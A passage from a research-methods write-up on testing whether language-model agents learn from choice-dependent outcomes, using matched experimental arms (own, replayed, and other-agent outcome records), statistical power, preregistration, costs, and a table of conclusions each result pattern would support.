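| $S_{\text{told}}-S_{\text{own}}$ | The agent fell short only because it could not act on what it knew |

The total benefit of experience also splits into parts:

$$S_{\text{own}}-S_{\text{none}}=(S_{\text{own}}-S_{\text{replay}})+(S_{\text{replay}}-S_{\text{blank}})+(S_{\text{blank}}-S_{\text{none}}).$$

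If the four scores were 82%, 55%, 50% and 50%, 27 points of the 32-point gain would come from outcomes that depended on the choices, 5 from outcomes that did not, and none from the record of attempts alone.

A score above 50% with replayed outcomes may seem impossible, but it could happen if both copies start out preferring Velk. When Velk is better, the replayed agent sees many successes and stays with it. When Velk is worse, it sees more failures and may switch to Dorrim. It would then choose the better tool more than half the time, although its choices never affected an outcome. Comparing own outcomes with a fixed 50% would miss this. (Church's bias is a smaller concern here, because the copies start out identical and nobody sees outcomes during the test.)

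For the arm with another agent's record, the researcher changes only "you used" to "another agent used". Because identical prompts give identical response probabilities, any real difference from the own-outcomes arm must come from that label or from hidden reasoning missing from the record. There is some reason to expect a difference, since Schubert and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 weighed good and bad results differently only for its own plays.

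An observer could get a high $S_{\text{other}}$ without using the results. If the first agent learned, it chose the better tool more often, so the observer could score well by imitating its recent choices. Giving another copy of the model the same record with the results hidden would show how high a score imitation alone can produce. Imitation is less of a problem in the own-outcomes arm, because the agent's earlier choices could reliably favour the better tool only if outcomes had influenced them.

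### Checks on the arms

The programmed ΔP is .4 in favour of the better tool, but in a short run the observed ΔP could be quite different by chance. To limit this, the experimenter can draw each tool's results from its own shuffled deck of ten, with eight successes in the better tool's deck and four in the other's. After ten uses of each tool, their success rates differ by exactly .4.

In the replayed arm, ΔP should be close to zero. The software has to draw this arm's list of compulsory choices separately. If both agents had to use the same tools on the same reports, half of the replayed results would come from the tool the second agent had just used. Even with separate lists, one half of a run could easily show a ΔP of .15 in either direction. The average over both halves of 12 runs should usually be within about .06 of zero. The researcher should report every value and keep every run,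 because dropping runs according to what the agents chose would spoil the comparison.

Details of the prompt can also reveal the better tool. For example, failures may take longer, which would show in the log's timestamps, or an error message may name the tool's server. The software should remove timestamps and use the same wording for both tools. In the arm with no history, the agent gets the same kind of question before and after the reversal. A score reliably above 50% in this arm would mean that the test questions reveal the answer.

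All prompts should have the same length too. *VibeMemBench* (2026) added a passage about cooking dumplings and the weather to coding agents' prompts. None of the three models improved, but the passage was shorter than the real memories it replaced. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) padded every version of a memory to the same number of tokens and registered that comparison in advance. In the two-tool experiment, prompts in the arms without a record could include an equally long log about an unrelated job.

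### Twelve matched sets

A matched set consists of one run of every arm, all with the same tool names, the same better tool and the same reports. The researcher runs 12 sets, with new names and a new coin toss for each. Each arm contributes one score per set, so the sample size is 12, not the 960 reports or 480 test answers in an arm.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) gives a precedent for matching the arms of an experiment. It split runs into copies with the same task state, settings and remaining budget, then left each copy's memory intact, erased it or replaced it with an equally long memory from another task. Average success fell by 14.1 points with an empty memory and by 11.5 with another task's memory.

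Repeating the sets is essential because agents can react to a reversal in very different ways. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a model trained on human choices in psychology experiments, on a two-option task in which the better option switched after 50 trials. On average, Centaur moved away from the old option only weakly, and with some random seeds not at all.

If the model does better with its own outcomes than with replayed ones in all 12 sets, the two-sided sign-flip p-value is 2/4,096, or about .0005. Showing that two arms perform equally well is harder. If the difference between them varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 20 points, a 95% interval extends about 12.7 points either side of the average. Even an observed average difference of zero would then not rule out a true difference of 10 points. Ruling that out would take about 18 sets.

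### Decisions before the first run

The researcher should settle the following before collecting any data:

- the main comparison, here $S_{\text{own}}-S_{\text{replay}}$
- the number of sets and the times of the two tests
- the exact instructions, which must be the same in every arm
- what to do with invalid answers and interrupted runs
- the smallest difference that would matter
- the conclusion that each pattern of results would support.

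Naming one main comparison makes it less tempting to emphasise whichever difference turns out largest. *ReplayLens* (2026), an audit of how agents use outcomes, treats only one of its comparisons as confirmatory. The instructions can also change the result greatly. When Ye told agents to reuse the last successful tool and switch after a failure, GPT-5.5's score for following the changes rose from .14 to .86, while MiMo-V2.5's rose only from .13 to .15.

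Nakayashiki's software blocked all model calls until it had verified the public, timestamped copy of his plan. He also chose in advance the term he would use for each possible result, and checked whether his conclusions would still hold if every missing answer had gone against them. These precautions take little effort and leave a researcher less room to reinterpret a disappointing result.

### If training changes the weights

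When the model learns through training, each run starts from the same checkpoint and the test prompt contains no history, so anything the model learned must be in its weights. This changes several arms. Supervised training on the better tool replaces the stated reliabilities, and the untrained checkpoint replaces the arm with no history. For the arm without outcomes, a clone trains on the own-outcomes model's choices without its rewards, as in Schulz's first experiment. The clone's score measures the effect of practising those choices. The arm with another agent's record is no longer useful, because identical training data and settings produce identical weights.

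The compulsory choices become even more important. Suppose the model picks Velk 99% of the time when Dorrim becomes the better tool. If the model learned only from its own choices, it would change very slowly, because the average update is proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of Velk choices in the training data. If the software makes half of the choices and splits them equally between the tools, $q$ falls to about .75 and the model learns roughly 19 times as fast.

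Schulz wrote the answers and rewards for his second experiment in advance, so he could check before training that the noncontingent rewards were independent of the answers. In the replayed arm, the model makes half of the choices itself, so the researcher can check ΔP only afterwards. If the test itself involves training, as Schulz's did, each copy also needs a fresh optimizer.

### Costs and a smaller version

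With frozen weights, three arms need 80 reports each and all six need 40 test answers each, which makes 480 calls to the model per set and 5,760 in total. Nakayashiki paid $543.41 for about 124,000 requests to 11 models, or 0.44 cents per request. At that price, the experiment would cost about $25, although longer prompts or an expensive model could multiply that several times. It becomes expensive when each report is a full coding task or when every run requires training. The version with training needs 48 training runs, because the untrained checkpoint needs none.

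If there is room for only three arms with frozen weights, the best three are own outcomes, replayed outcomes and stated reliabilities. The replayed arm tests the contingency. The stated reliabilities show whether the agent can use the information at all. Without that arm, a poor score with its own outcomes would be hard to interpret. Randomising and reversing which tool is better already sets the expected score without information at 50%, so the arms with no outcomes and no history mainly check for design mistakes. The smaller version cannot test the effect of attributing the record to another agent. With training, the clone is a better third arm than supervised training on the right answer, because practice accounted for most of the benefit in Schulz's first experiment.

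The table gives the strongest conclusion that each pattern of results would support. These conclusions apply only to the model, instructions and task used in the experiment with frozen weights. "Higher" means clearly above what chance would produce, and "similar" means the interval excludes any difference large enough to matter.

| Result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| Stated reliabilities score near 50% | The agent did not use the success rates even when it was told them, so a low score with its own outcomes does not show a failure to learn. |
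| Stated reliabilities score high, but own outcomes score near 50% on both tests | The agent showed no sign of learning which tool worked better. |
| Own outcomes score higher than replayed outcomes before the reversal, but the agent still prefers the old tool at the end | Outcomes that depended on the agent's choices shaped its first preference, but it did not revise that preference in time. |
| Own and replayed outcomes have similar scores, both above 50% | The agent chose better than chance, but not because the outcomes depended on its choices. |
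| Own outcomes score higher than no outcomes, with no replayed arm | Seeing outcomes improved the agent's choices, but the outcomes may not have needed to depend on them. |
| Own outcomes score higher than replayed outcomes on both tests | The agent learned from outcomes because they depended on its choices, and it adjusted when the better tool changed. |
| The same, and another agent's record scores similarly to own outcomes | The agent learned from the link between choices and outcomes, and attributing the choices to another agent made no important difference. |
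| The same, but another agent's record scores lower than own outcomes | The agent learned from that link, and did better when the record was presented as its own or included its hidden reasoning. |
| No history scores higher than 50% | The questions reveal the better tool, so the researcher should fix them and repeat the experiment. |
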